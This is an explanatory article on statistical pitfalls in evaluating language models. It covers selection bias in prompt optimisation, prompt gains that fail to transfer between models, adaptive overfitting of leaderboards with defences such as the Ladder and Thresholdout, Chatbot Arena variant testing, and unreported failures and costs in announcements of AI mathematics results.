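The CivilComments prompts changed how Gemma answered. Marchenko and Somov also measured accuracy on whichever class the model handled worse, toxic or harmless. Fourteen of the 36 prompts significantly raised it and 17 significantly lowered it, mostly by making the model more or less likely to call a comment toxic. The largest rise was 5.5 points. Someone who reported only this measure could have claimed a gain well above chance, but no prompt significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test, and five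 made it worse.

The Reality Check can also miss real gains, particularly when many candidates are bad. It treats every candidate as equal to the benchmark when it simulates luck, so a bad prompt with noisy results raises the level that a good prompt has to reach. *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* (2014), a set of lecture slides, describes two remedies by the economist Peter Hansen: reducing the influence of candidates clearly worse than the benchmark, and dividing each gain by its standard error. In Hansen's example with two candidates, where the better one also has less noisy results, dividing by the standard error raises the chance of detecting the real advantage from about 15% to about 53%. An open contest is likely to attract some very poor prompts, so these changes could matter there.

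### How the worst group distorts a gain

To measure a worst-group gain, the analyst makes two selections, first the best prompt and then the lowest of its group scores. Each group contains only part of the test, so its score is noisier than the overall score. In Marchenko and Somov's three pools, the chance baseline for the worst group was 2.9 to 3.5 times the baseline for the whole test. The choice of group was also unstable on CivilComments, where the starting prompt's worst group on the real test was still its worst in only 44% of the redrawn sets.

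Marchenko and Somov isolated the effect of grouping by splitting the MultiNLI examples at random. On the undivided test, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts showed significant gains. When they split the same answers into ten random groups, typically none of the prompts showed a significant worst-group gain. The prompts were as good as before, but the split had made their gains too hard to detect.

Taking the minimum across groups can hide a real gain in one of them. On the multilingual task, the starting prompt did worst in Amharic, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. One optimised prompt raised this to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. Its German score fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, a change within the range of noise, and German became the worst group. The worst-group gain was therefore 2.4 points (74.5 minus 72.1), which is not significant. Another prompt gained less in Amharic, 5.5 points,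 but had a higher worst-group gain of 3.4 points. The first prompt would be the better choice for helping Amharic speakers, even though the second has the higher minimum.

Marchenko and Somov identified Amharic as the starting prompt's worst language on the same test they used to measure the gain, which introduced selection bias into the baseline. They estimate that this inflated the gain by less than a twentieth. The one-line edits provide another check because they show what a simple change in strictness can do. The best edit caught 76% of the toxic Amharic comments and wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless ones. The optimised prompt caught 85% and wrongly flagged 29%, so it was better at distinguishing toxic comments from harmless ones.

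### Gains that depend on the model

Four optimised prompts significantly improved results for the group that had started out worst, two on the multilingual task and two on MultiNLI. Marchenko and Somov then ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the starting prompts, but none of the four gains carried over.

| Task | Gain on Gemma 3 12B | Effect on GPT-4o-mini | Effect on Qwen3-235B |
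|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual toxicity (Amharic) | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Multilingual toxicity (Amharic) | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| MultiNLI (*verbatim* genre) | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| MultiNLI (*verbatim* genre) | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

Three of the four MultiNLI effects on the other models were significant losses. The winner's curse can't explain these losses, because it would shrink a lucky gain towards zero, not reverse it. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the prompts had adapted to Gemma's pattern of mistakes. An instruction that corrects one model's tendency to miss contradictions could make another model report too many. The evidence covers only four prompts, two tasks and two further models.

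Larger transfer tests give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested each of 11 models on 400 questions about whether one text follows from another, using prompts optimised for the other ten models. Accuracy averaged 1.4 points below each model's own baseline. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimised for DeepSeek-V3 usually also helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, though generally less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. In a few cases they did worse than the starting prompts.

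*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortens the worked examples in prompts and then tests them on six models. The prompts usually transferred between models. Longer examples transferred best, and two models' prompts averaged at least 90% accuracy on the other five. But these scores don't measure how much a borrowed prompt improves on the other model's baseline. A capable model might score 90% with many prompts, so this result doesn't contradict the gains that failed to transfer.

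Marchenko and Somov were less successful at predicting their own results. After the CivilComments study, they wrote down 18 predictions for five follow-up studies before collecting any of the follow-up data. Five of the predictions held, four held in part and nine failed.

One of Marchenko and Somov's failed predictions was that the best worst-group gain on the multilingual task would be at most 3.1 points, a noise ceiling they had estimated from the one-line edits. The actual gain was 3.4. The optimised prompts had changed about twice as many answers as the edits did, so their scores were noisier, and a ceiling calculated from those prompts was 4.4. The gain was below this second ceiling, but they counted the prediction as a failure because they had fixed the 3.1 limit in advance.

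They had also expected the optimisers to discard some better prompts. Across 12 searches, the best candidate in each seemed to beat the chosen prompt by 2.1 points on average. But when they picked the best candidate using one half of the test and compared it with the chosen prompt on the other half, the difference was −0.1 points, so the apparent advantage was due to chance.

### Hints, plans and answers in the prompt

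A gain can be real and still show little about the model's own ability, because a prompt can supply part of the solution. "Think step by step" contains no knowledge of the task, but a list of steps for a particular kind of problem gives the model a plan, and a prompt may even contain the answer. An expert writing prompts for a contest may unintentionally add more and more of this help, since each addition raises the score.

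The search process can leak test answers into a prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't. The software around a prompt can also leak answers. Mirzaei cites research by Huang and colleagues, which found that reported gains from letting a model correct itself often came from using the right answer to decide when the model should stop.

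In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved about 55% of the puzzles, proposed new prompts for eight models that solved between 6% and 32% with the starting prompt. Some optimisers also received explanations of errors, which could include the correct move. The final test used different puzzles, so a prompt couldn't succeed just by listing moves from the earlier ones. But it could still give the weaker model general chess advice that the model wouldn't have produced itself.

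The most direct way to test suspected hints is for the organisers to delete one fact, formula or step at a time and rerun the prompt on the same questions. If deleting a single number returns the score to the baseline, the prompt was probably supplying the answer. The result is less clear for general advice. Deleting "check whether the king can escape" might lower a chess score either because the advice gave the model knowledge it lacked or because it prompted the model to use knowledge it already had. If the organisers try many deletions, the largest drop will be partly luck, so it needs a second run.

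Testing a prompt on new tasks can show whether it supplies an answer or a method. A prompt that contains the solution to one problem should be of little use on another problem of the same kind, while a good plan should still work. Testing it on different kinds of task shows how general the help is. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, prompts raised scores by 7.1 points on the task they were written for and lowered them by 0.3 on the four others. The exception was a pair of instruction-following tasks, which shared their gains of 19 and 12 points. The improvements were real but mostly specific to a task, so they are weak evidence of a broad hidden ability.

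Giving the same prompt to a weaker model shows how much of the solution the prompt itself supplies. Suppose a strong model rises from 40% to 70% with the winning prompt, and a much weaker one rises from 10% to 65%. The prompt has almost removed the difference between them, so it probably contains most of what the task requires. If the weaker model doesn't improve, the prompt may be drawing on an ability that only the strong model has, or it may not suit the weaker model, as happened with Marchenko and Somov's prompts on models of similar accuracy. Searching for a prompt for the weaker model, with the same effort, would help distinguish these explanations.

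How much a hint matters depends on the claim. A plan written by a chemist is a fair part of the set-up if the organisers claim that a chemist can solve a problem with the model's help, but not if they claim that the model can work out the plan itself.

### When the default prompt understates a model

Using one standard prompt and forbidding any search also gives misleading scores, since the prompt can suit one model and hamper another. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. They tested six models on 11 tasks with about 40 sensible prompts per task, and compared the results with scores on a public leaderboard.

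Some published scores were far too low. The default instruction for the BGE models was "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", even for classifying the mood of tweets. On that task and two others, the published scores were near the bottom of the range that other prompts produced. Other published scores were too high. A Qwen3 model's published score on a search task was in the upper part of its range, and most of the models had published scores above what a typical prompt produced.

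Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that trying a few prompts could raise a score by up to 10 points. One BGE model moved from fifth place to third when they gave it its best prompts and left the others with their defaults. They chose and scored the best prompts on the same data, so part of these improvements is luck. This problem doesn't apply in the same way to the unsuitable default, which scored low compared with the whole range of prompts and not just the best one.

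Optimising prompts separately for each model can change which model ranks first. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) did this for five models on eight datasets. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is unchanged, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when the order is reversed. The average was 0.23, which means that about four of the ten pairs of models swapped order on a typical dataset. The best model also changed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

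Some of that reordering may be noise, because Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once and models with nearly equal scores can change places by chance. Aali and colleagues found that rankings changed on three of their seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.8 points with the fixed prompt and trailed by 2.2 points when each used its best prompt. Both gaps were smaller than the margins of error, which were about 3 points, so this change could be due to chance. On a benchmark of medical calculations, o3 Mini led by 13 points with the fixed prompt, but the two models were practically equal with their best prompts, at 34.7% and 35.3%. The optimisers never saw the test questions, so the medical result is good evidence that the fixed prompt had understated Claude's ability.

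Test settings can lower a model's score, just as a poor prompt can. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran three prompt optimisers on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 percentage points, far more than the gains from luck in Marchenko and Somov's pools. The optimised prompts led the model to reason before answering, but the test limited responses to 200 tokens, so 14% to 47% of them ended before giving an answer. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the missing answers appeared and the scores rose further.

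## Searches guided by a shared leaderboard

In the earlier arithmetic for the invented contest, each contestant wrote a prompt without seeing anyone else's score. Suppose the organisers instead post every score on a public leaderboard, and contestants copy the leading prompts, change a few words and submit again. Contestants can now learn something about the 100 test questions from each score and use it in later prompts. If a prompt gains two points when someone adds "answer briefly", brevity may help in general or only on these questions, but contestants keep the phrase either way. A search in which later candidates depend on earlier results is called adaptive, and the score inflation it causes is called adaptive overfitting.

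### How fast the error can grow

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, compare the two kinds of search. If people fix k prompts before anyone sees a result, the chance that any score on n questions misses its true rate by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Solving for ε gives a largest error of order √((log k)/n). Going from 100 prompts to 10,000 multiplies this by only about 1.4.

The bound depends on the number of candidate prompts, and an adaptive search has far more of them than a fixed list because each possible score could lead the crowd to a different next prompt. A test of n questions has n + 1 possible scores, so after k rounds the search could have ended at any of roughly (n + 1)^k prompts. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k, whereas for a fixed list it grows only as log k. In the worst case the error is of order √(k/n), so going from 100 submissions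 to 10,000 multiplies it by 10, unless the score reaches 100% first.

### A high score built from guesses

A contestant who knows none of the answers to a yes-or-no test can reach this worst case:

1. Submit k random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least half.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give.
4. Submit the resulting list.

With 100 lists and 100 questions, about 54 lists score 50 or more, and these average 53.7 right answers. On any one question, an average of about 29 of these 54 lists are right, with a standard deviation of 3.7, and 27 would be a tie. A majority vote among them is right on about 71% of the questions, compared with an average of 62.5% for the best single list out of 100. With 1,000 lists, the majority vote is right on about 96%, compared with 66.2% for the best single list.

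The contestant has learned nothing that applies to other questions. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The combined list scored far above half on those 4,000 but about half on the rest. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also used the lists that scored below half, after reversing every answer in them. On 1,000 questions, he raised the displayed score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

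In a prompt contest with published questions, someone could do the same by writing the combined answers into the prompt. If the questions are secret, the nearest equivalent is to combine instructions that each seemed to help. In Biau's idealised pool of 1,024 prompts, built from ten yes-or-no choices, the luck of the separate choices adds up. A crowd could test the starting prompt and ten single changes, then combine all the changes that raised the score into a twelfth entry. Those twelve submissions would be enough to find the luckiest prompt in the pool, whose error averages 2.52 standard deviations, compared with 1.63 for the best of twelve independent prompts. Real instructions interact, so a real crowd would gain less from combining them.

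### Adjusting a prompt by hand

Researchers can fit a prompt to a test without intending to. Tom Silver's essay *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) describes a researcher who gets a disappointing result, rewords the prompt and runs the same test again. Each change is small, but the changes accumulate over a long project. Silver regards this as the old mistake of tuning a model's settings on the test set, made worse because there are so many ways to reword a prompt.

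He tried it deliberately with GPT-4.1 on ten planning tasks. By rewording the prompt, he found one version with which the model solved 80% of the tasks and another with which it solved 30%. The better prompt asked the model to narrate the plan as a story, while the worse one asked it to plan step by step and explain its reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the better prompt could hardly tell how much he had reworded it.

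The 50-point gap is weak evidence of how much the wording matters. If every prompt truly solved 55% of such tasks, and errors were independent, about one in ten prompts would solve eight or more out of ten tasks, and about one in ten would solve three or fewer. Someone who tried 20 such prompts would find both extremes about three times in four. Silver recommends adjusting prompts on separate tasks and reporting as much as possible about the process. He also passes on Nishanth Kumar's suggestion to have a language model paraphrase the final prompt and to report the paraphrase's score too. A large drop would suggest that the result depended on the exact wording.

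### The Ladder

Organisers can slow adaptive overfitting by revealing less. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it beats the contestant's old best by a set margin η:

1. Score each submission privately.
2. If it is the contestant's first, or beats the displayed score by more than η, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, display the old score again.

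With a margin of 5 points, a contestant whose submissions score 50, 53, 57, 59 and 61 sees 50, 50, 55, 55 and 60. The displayed score can rise at most about 20 times, however many prompts she submits. This limits the number of different histories she could see, and so the number of prompts that the feedback could lead her to. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed best score is then off by at most about

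((log kn)/n)^(1/3).

The guarantee assumes that the questions are a random sample of the tasks that matter. It covers only the best score, which still partly reflects the luck of choosing the best of many. The guarantee is also weak for short tests. With 100 questions, the cube root of 1/n is 0.215, or 21.5 points, and the logarithm makes it larger. Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 points requires about 1,000 questions and a precision of 1 point requires about a million, leaving out the logarithm.

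Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, equal to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Zheng defeated it by swapping two answers at a time. Two nearly identical sets of answers differ on so few questions that the standard error is tiny, so even a gain of two answers counts as a new record. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small samples.

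Sharing scores outside the system weakens the Ladder further, because its simplest form keeps a separate best score for each account. For someone with M accounts, Zheng's bound on the error is of order

((M log k)/n)^(1/3).

The Ladder always displays an account's first score, so it works like an ordinary leaderboard for someone who opens a new account for every submission. A hundred contestants who post their prompts and scores in a forum are in the same position as one person with a hundred accounts. By Zheng's bound, the test would have to be 100 times as long to give the same precision. Blum and Hardt describe a stricter variant that compares each new submission with the scores already on the leaderboard from any account, which removes the advantage of extra accounts. No variant helps if contestants have the questions and answers and can score prompts themselves.

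A leaderboard that reports several scores per entry also reveals more information. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes controlled attacks on four multi-task language-model benchmarks. The attacker saw either new records in the overall score or the task-by-task scores of entries that no earlier entry had matched on every task. Even this restricted feedback allowed attacks that inflated the best score and put the wrong entry first.

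### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a method that lets people consult a hidden test set many times. Contestants can do whatever they like with an open set of tasks, here the search set. A program called Thresholdout guards the holdout set:

1. Score the prompt on both sets.
2. Compare the gap between the two scores with a threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
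3. If the gap is smaller, return the search-set score.
4. If the gap is larger, return the holdout score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. Stop answering when the budget is used up.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a prompt scores 62% on the search set and 60% on the holdout set, its writer will usually get back 62% and learn only that the two scores are close. If the holdout score is 50% instead, the writer gets back a number near 50% and the budget shrinks. The noise keeps any single holdout question from having much influence on the answers.

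Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and assigned yes-or-no labels at random, so no rule could be right more than half the time. They then picked the 500 attributes that seemed most related to the labels and that passed a check on the holdout set. Without Thresholdout, a rule combining these attributes scored over 63% on both the training and holdout sets. When they checked the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak real connection to the labels, and the analyst still found a good rule with Thresholdout.

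The method assumes that both sets come from the same population. If the holdout tasks are harder, even prompts that aren't overfitted will show large gaps and use up the budget. To guarantee a precision of 10 points with 95% confidence for 100 prompts, the published formula requires about 1.4 million holdout questions, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

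Contestants may share the answers that Thresholdout gives them, because the protection holds whatever people do with those answers. But the organisers have to set a single budget for all contestants combined. If each account has its own budget, people who pool their answers can extract far more information about the holdout questions than the guarantee allows. The drawback of a shared budget is that a few careless or hostile contestants can use it up for everyone. The protection also fails if someone leaks the holdout questions or scores prompts on them without going through Thresholdout.

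### What contests and retests have found

Real searches have usually caused much less overfitting than the worst case allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade, then retested image classifiers on them. They followed the original selection procedures to collect images from the original sources, 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for the smaller CIFAR-10.

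On the new test sets, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to about 72%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a model that scored one point higher than another on the old test scored about 1.1 points higher on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 points higher on the new CIFAR-10 test. If adaptive overfitting had caused the drop, the lead of later models should have shrunk, because their developers had more chances to fit the old tests. Recht and colleagues nearly restored the old ImageNet scores by choosing the easiest of the new images, so they attribute the drop mainly to harder images.

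A retest of this kind can't fully separate overfitting from a change in difficulty. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits each test at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the highest-scoring entries, the effect was typically below 1 percentage point.

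One speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public test items. For these numbers √(k/n) is 2.8, so the worst-case bound on the error is too large to be useful. But the top tenth of entries did slightly better on the private part of the test than on the public part. The few contests with large gaps between public and private scores mostly had very small tests or private items of a different kind from the public ones. One of them had only 90 public items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum, and the invented contest has 100.

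One explanation, which Blum and Hardt offered before these studies, is that contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are imitating the Ladder. Another is based on how much information the winning entry could have absorbed from the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure this by the length of the description of the entry that a referee would need if they knew the field well but had learned nothing from the test.

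For prompts, this second explanation is only partly reassuring. If ten yes-or-no choices determine a prompt, there are only 1,024 possible prompts, however the crowd searches among them. On a test of 10,000 questions, all 1,024 scores are then within 2.3 percentage points of their true rates, with 95% confidence. On a test of 100 questions, the margin is 23 points. If a prompt is instead 100 words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 1,024, there are so many possible prompts that the margin is almost 19 points even with 10,000 questions.

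*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) observes that no study, including those from 2019, has isolated the effect of tuning every competing model on the test set. People who share a leaderboard do something similar with their prompts.

### Recent contests

There is less evidence from contests with language models, and it is less reassuring. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers a contest in which people improved the prompts and workflows of language-model agents. Several entries tied for the best public planning score, 72.73%. On the private test, one of these, which relied on varied worked examples, fell by 9 points, and three others, which used methods such as repeated self-review, fell by 18. Another entry, with explicit rules against making things up, fell by 26, and one rose by 18.

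The retrospective attributes these differences to prompting strategy, but most of the scores are multiples of 1/11, which suggests about 11 tasks on each side. Two scores from separate sets of 11 tasks would differ by about 19 points by chance alone. Entries chosen for their top public score would also tend to fall even without adaptive search. The results show how unreliable such a small leaderboard is, but they can't establish that self-review causes overfitting.

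Copying can also make a leaderboard misleading. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a Kaggle reasoning contest in which people shared an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. It scored 0.856 on the public test and 0.832 on the private one. The paper's author had an entry that scored higher on the private test, at 0.860, but its public score of 0.844 was middling, so anyone choosing by the leaderboard would have discarded it. He warns that people can lightly disguise a shared adapter and submit it as many seemingly independent entries. Ten such entries near the top would look like ten confirmations of one method, although chance would have affected all their scores in the same way.

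One contestant's records from a contest in measuring muscles on ultrasound images show that the leaderboard was a fair guide overall, but that the gain from the final fine-tuning was luck. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports that changes moved the public and private scores in the same direction in 45 of 65 comparisons. Late in the contest, the contestant tried about 20 small corrections and kept the best ones, which improved the public score by 0.00921 but made the private score worse by 0.00025.

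The organisers of ARC Prize, a contest on abstract visual puzzles, changed its design because of this risk. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) estimates that entrants in four contests had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that the next contest used one set of 120 tasks for the leaderboard and another 120 for the final result. Entrants could adapt to the first set but received no feedback on the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that this contest drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams and that the best final score was 24%.

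### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's users write their own prompts instead of using a fixed set of test questions. They compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model there and could then publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

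Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it supports the original complaint, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise. Singh and colleagues also describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that its rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows.

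The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena points out that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Part of the simulated gain is also real, since some variants are better than others. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points per variant. The identical copies had standard errors closer to 11 points, and at that level the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 24 points too high.

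New votes dilute this luck, because users cast them after the company has chosen its variant. If the published rating averages old and new votes, an excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. The Arena chose to rely on new votes instead. Its April 2026 rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allow developers to test several variants privately, but a released model's score counts as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after its release.

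Companies receive conversations from their Arena tests and can train models on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on the Arena itself. If training on this data also produces a gain there, new votes won't remove it, because the model will have become better at pleasing the Arena's users.

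## Successes announced without the failures

A computer-checked proof stays correct no matter how many people failed to find it. But the announcement of one success doesn't show how often such attempts work, how much they cost in total, or how much of the work people did themselves.

### How a rare success becomes likely

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

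1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try succeeds with a small probability p, it takes about 3/p tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 300 tries at a success rate of 1%, 3,000 at 0.1% and 30,000 at 0.01%. If 30,000 people each try once, at least one success is likely at all three rates. Someone who hears only about the success can't tell which rate is the true one, even though the highest is 100 times the lowest.

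The cost of a success is just as hard to infer. If each person makes one $10 try, the person who succeeds has spent $10 whatever the success rate p is, but the group spends an average of $10/p per success, which is $1,000 at a rate of 1% and $100,000 at 0.01%.

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a ChatGPT Pro subscription to prove a conjecture that had defeated professionals. We can't tell from his success how many other subscribers gave the model an open problem and got nothing. The number of people trying has probably grown fast. According to *AI in math* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August.

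Real tries are rarely independent draws at a single rate, because a model finds some problems easy and can't do others at all. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model of 2025, on 48 very hard problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight. If every problem had had the same one-in-eight chance each time, the two runs would have solved about 11 between them. Instead, four problems came up both times, and most of the second run went on problems that the model couldn't solve. (The example is out of date as a measure of ability: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that newer model's score on the same test as 98%.)

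### What announcements leave out

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that most public evidence about AI in mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions, and that people announce successes but not failures. He says they often don't disclose how many attempts were made, how much human help and computing power were used, or how much of the solution had already been published. He doesn't estimate the size of the bias, since the essay is mainly about what mathematicians should value if AI can do research.

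Tao also writes the disputed claim as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. One checked proof identifies the tool, task and field and shows that the result is correct, but it doesn't establish the expense, supervision or success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, make the same complaint when they call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", where the denominator is the total number of problems attempted and tries made.

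The most embarrassing errors have come from overlooking earlier publications. Many of the announcements concern Erdős problems, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that the model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a supposedly open Erdős problem that turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection contest for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

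Even when the number of attempts is published, the success rate can be wrong if different kinds of success are counted together. In one study, a model screened 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and experts then checked the promising answers. The study reported 13 results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13/700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include problems for which the model found an old solution, and some of the 700 weren't open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four open problems that the model solved on its own.

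### Studies that count the failures

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, settled their list of problems before the search. An open-source library then held 353 statements from Erdős problems written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They ran Google DeepMind's agent AlphaProof Nexus on all 353. The agent stopped working on a statement if it had no proof after 3,000 rounds of drafting and correction.

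The agent resolved nine Erdős statements, or 2.5%. These belong to seven numbered problems, four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider unambiguously resolved. The number solved could therefore be given as nine, seven or four, so a report has to state what it is counting. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

Tsoukalas and colleagues give the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem, but this covers only the solved ones. They acknowledge that it leaves out the full cost of discovery, because they had to search all 353 problems to find the tractable ones. If each search had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solved problem. The true figure is probably higher, since a failed search continues until it reaches its limit.

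They then compared four versions of the agent, but only on the nine statements that the most elaborate version had already solved. The simplest version also solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. This surprising result suggests that much of the added complexity was unnecessary. But the comparison can't show whether the simplest version would have solved any of the other 344 statements.

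*h1* (2026), a paper on another theorem-proving agent, also counts only the cost of successful searches. On Erdős problem 125, the checking software timed out in every attempt by the new agent. With no successes there was no cost per success, so the problem dropped out of the cost comparison. Under this measure, a problem that an agent never solves can't raise its reported cost.

The cost per success can be more than ten times higher when failed attempts are included. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general-purpose models on the same 492 OEIS conjectures, giving each model one attempt per conjecture with a $50 limit. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost $10 on average. If its 345 failed attempts all used the full $50, the run cost about $18,700, and a person should expect to spend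 about $127 for each conjecture resolved.

Success rates also depend on the budget. When Adamczewski raised the limit to $200 for a random sample of 100 of the conjectures, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44%. The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear sign of levelling off.

### One attempt or many on the same problems

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially difficult and interesting. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405, which was over the limit.

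They then made further attempts with the same model, larger budgets and different agent set-ups, and published the failures along with the successes.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of the successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | none |

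The model succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7.3%, but hardly any of the problems had a success rate close to that average. It solved two of the 61 conjectures reliably, three some of the time, and the other 56 never. If every attempt had had a 7.3% chance of success, it would have solved about 13 conjectures at least once, not five.

The failures are harder to interpret because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem fails three times in a row about 30% of the time. Astra may therefore be able to solve a few of the 56. If the observed success rates on problems 548 and 571 are close to the true ones, a single attempt at either would have failed about two times in three.

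All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, 2% of the spending. An announcement that named the five problems and gave the cost of each successful attempt would have been accurate but would have omitted 98% of the spending.

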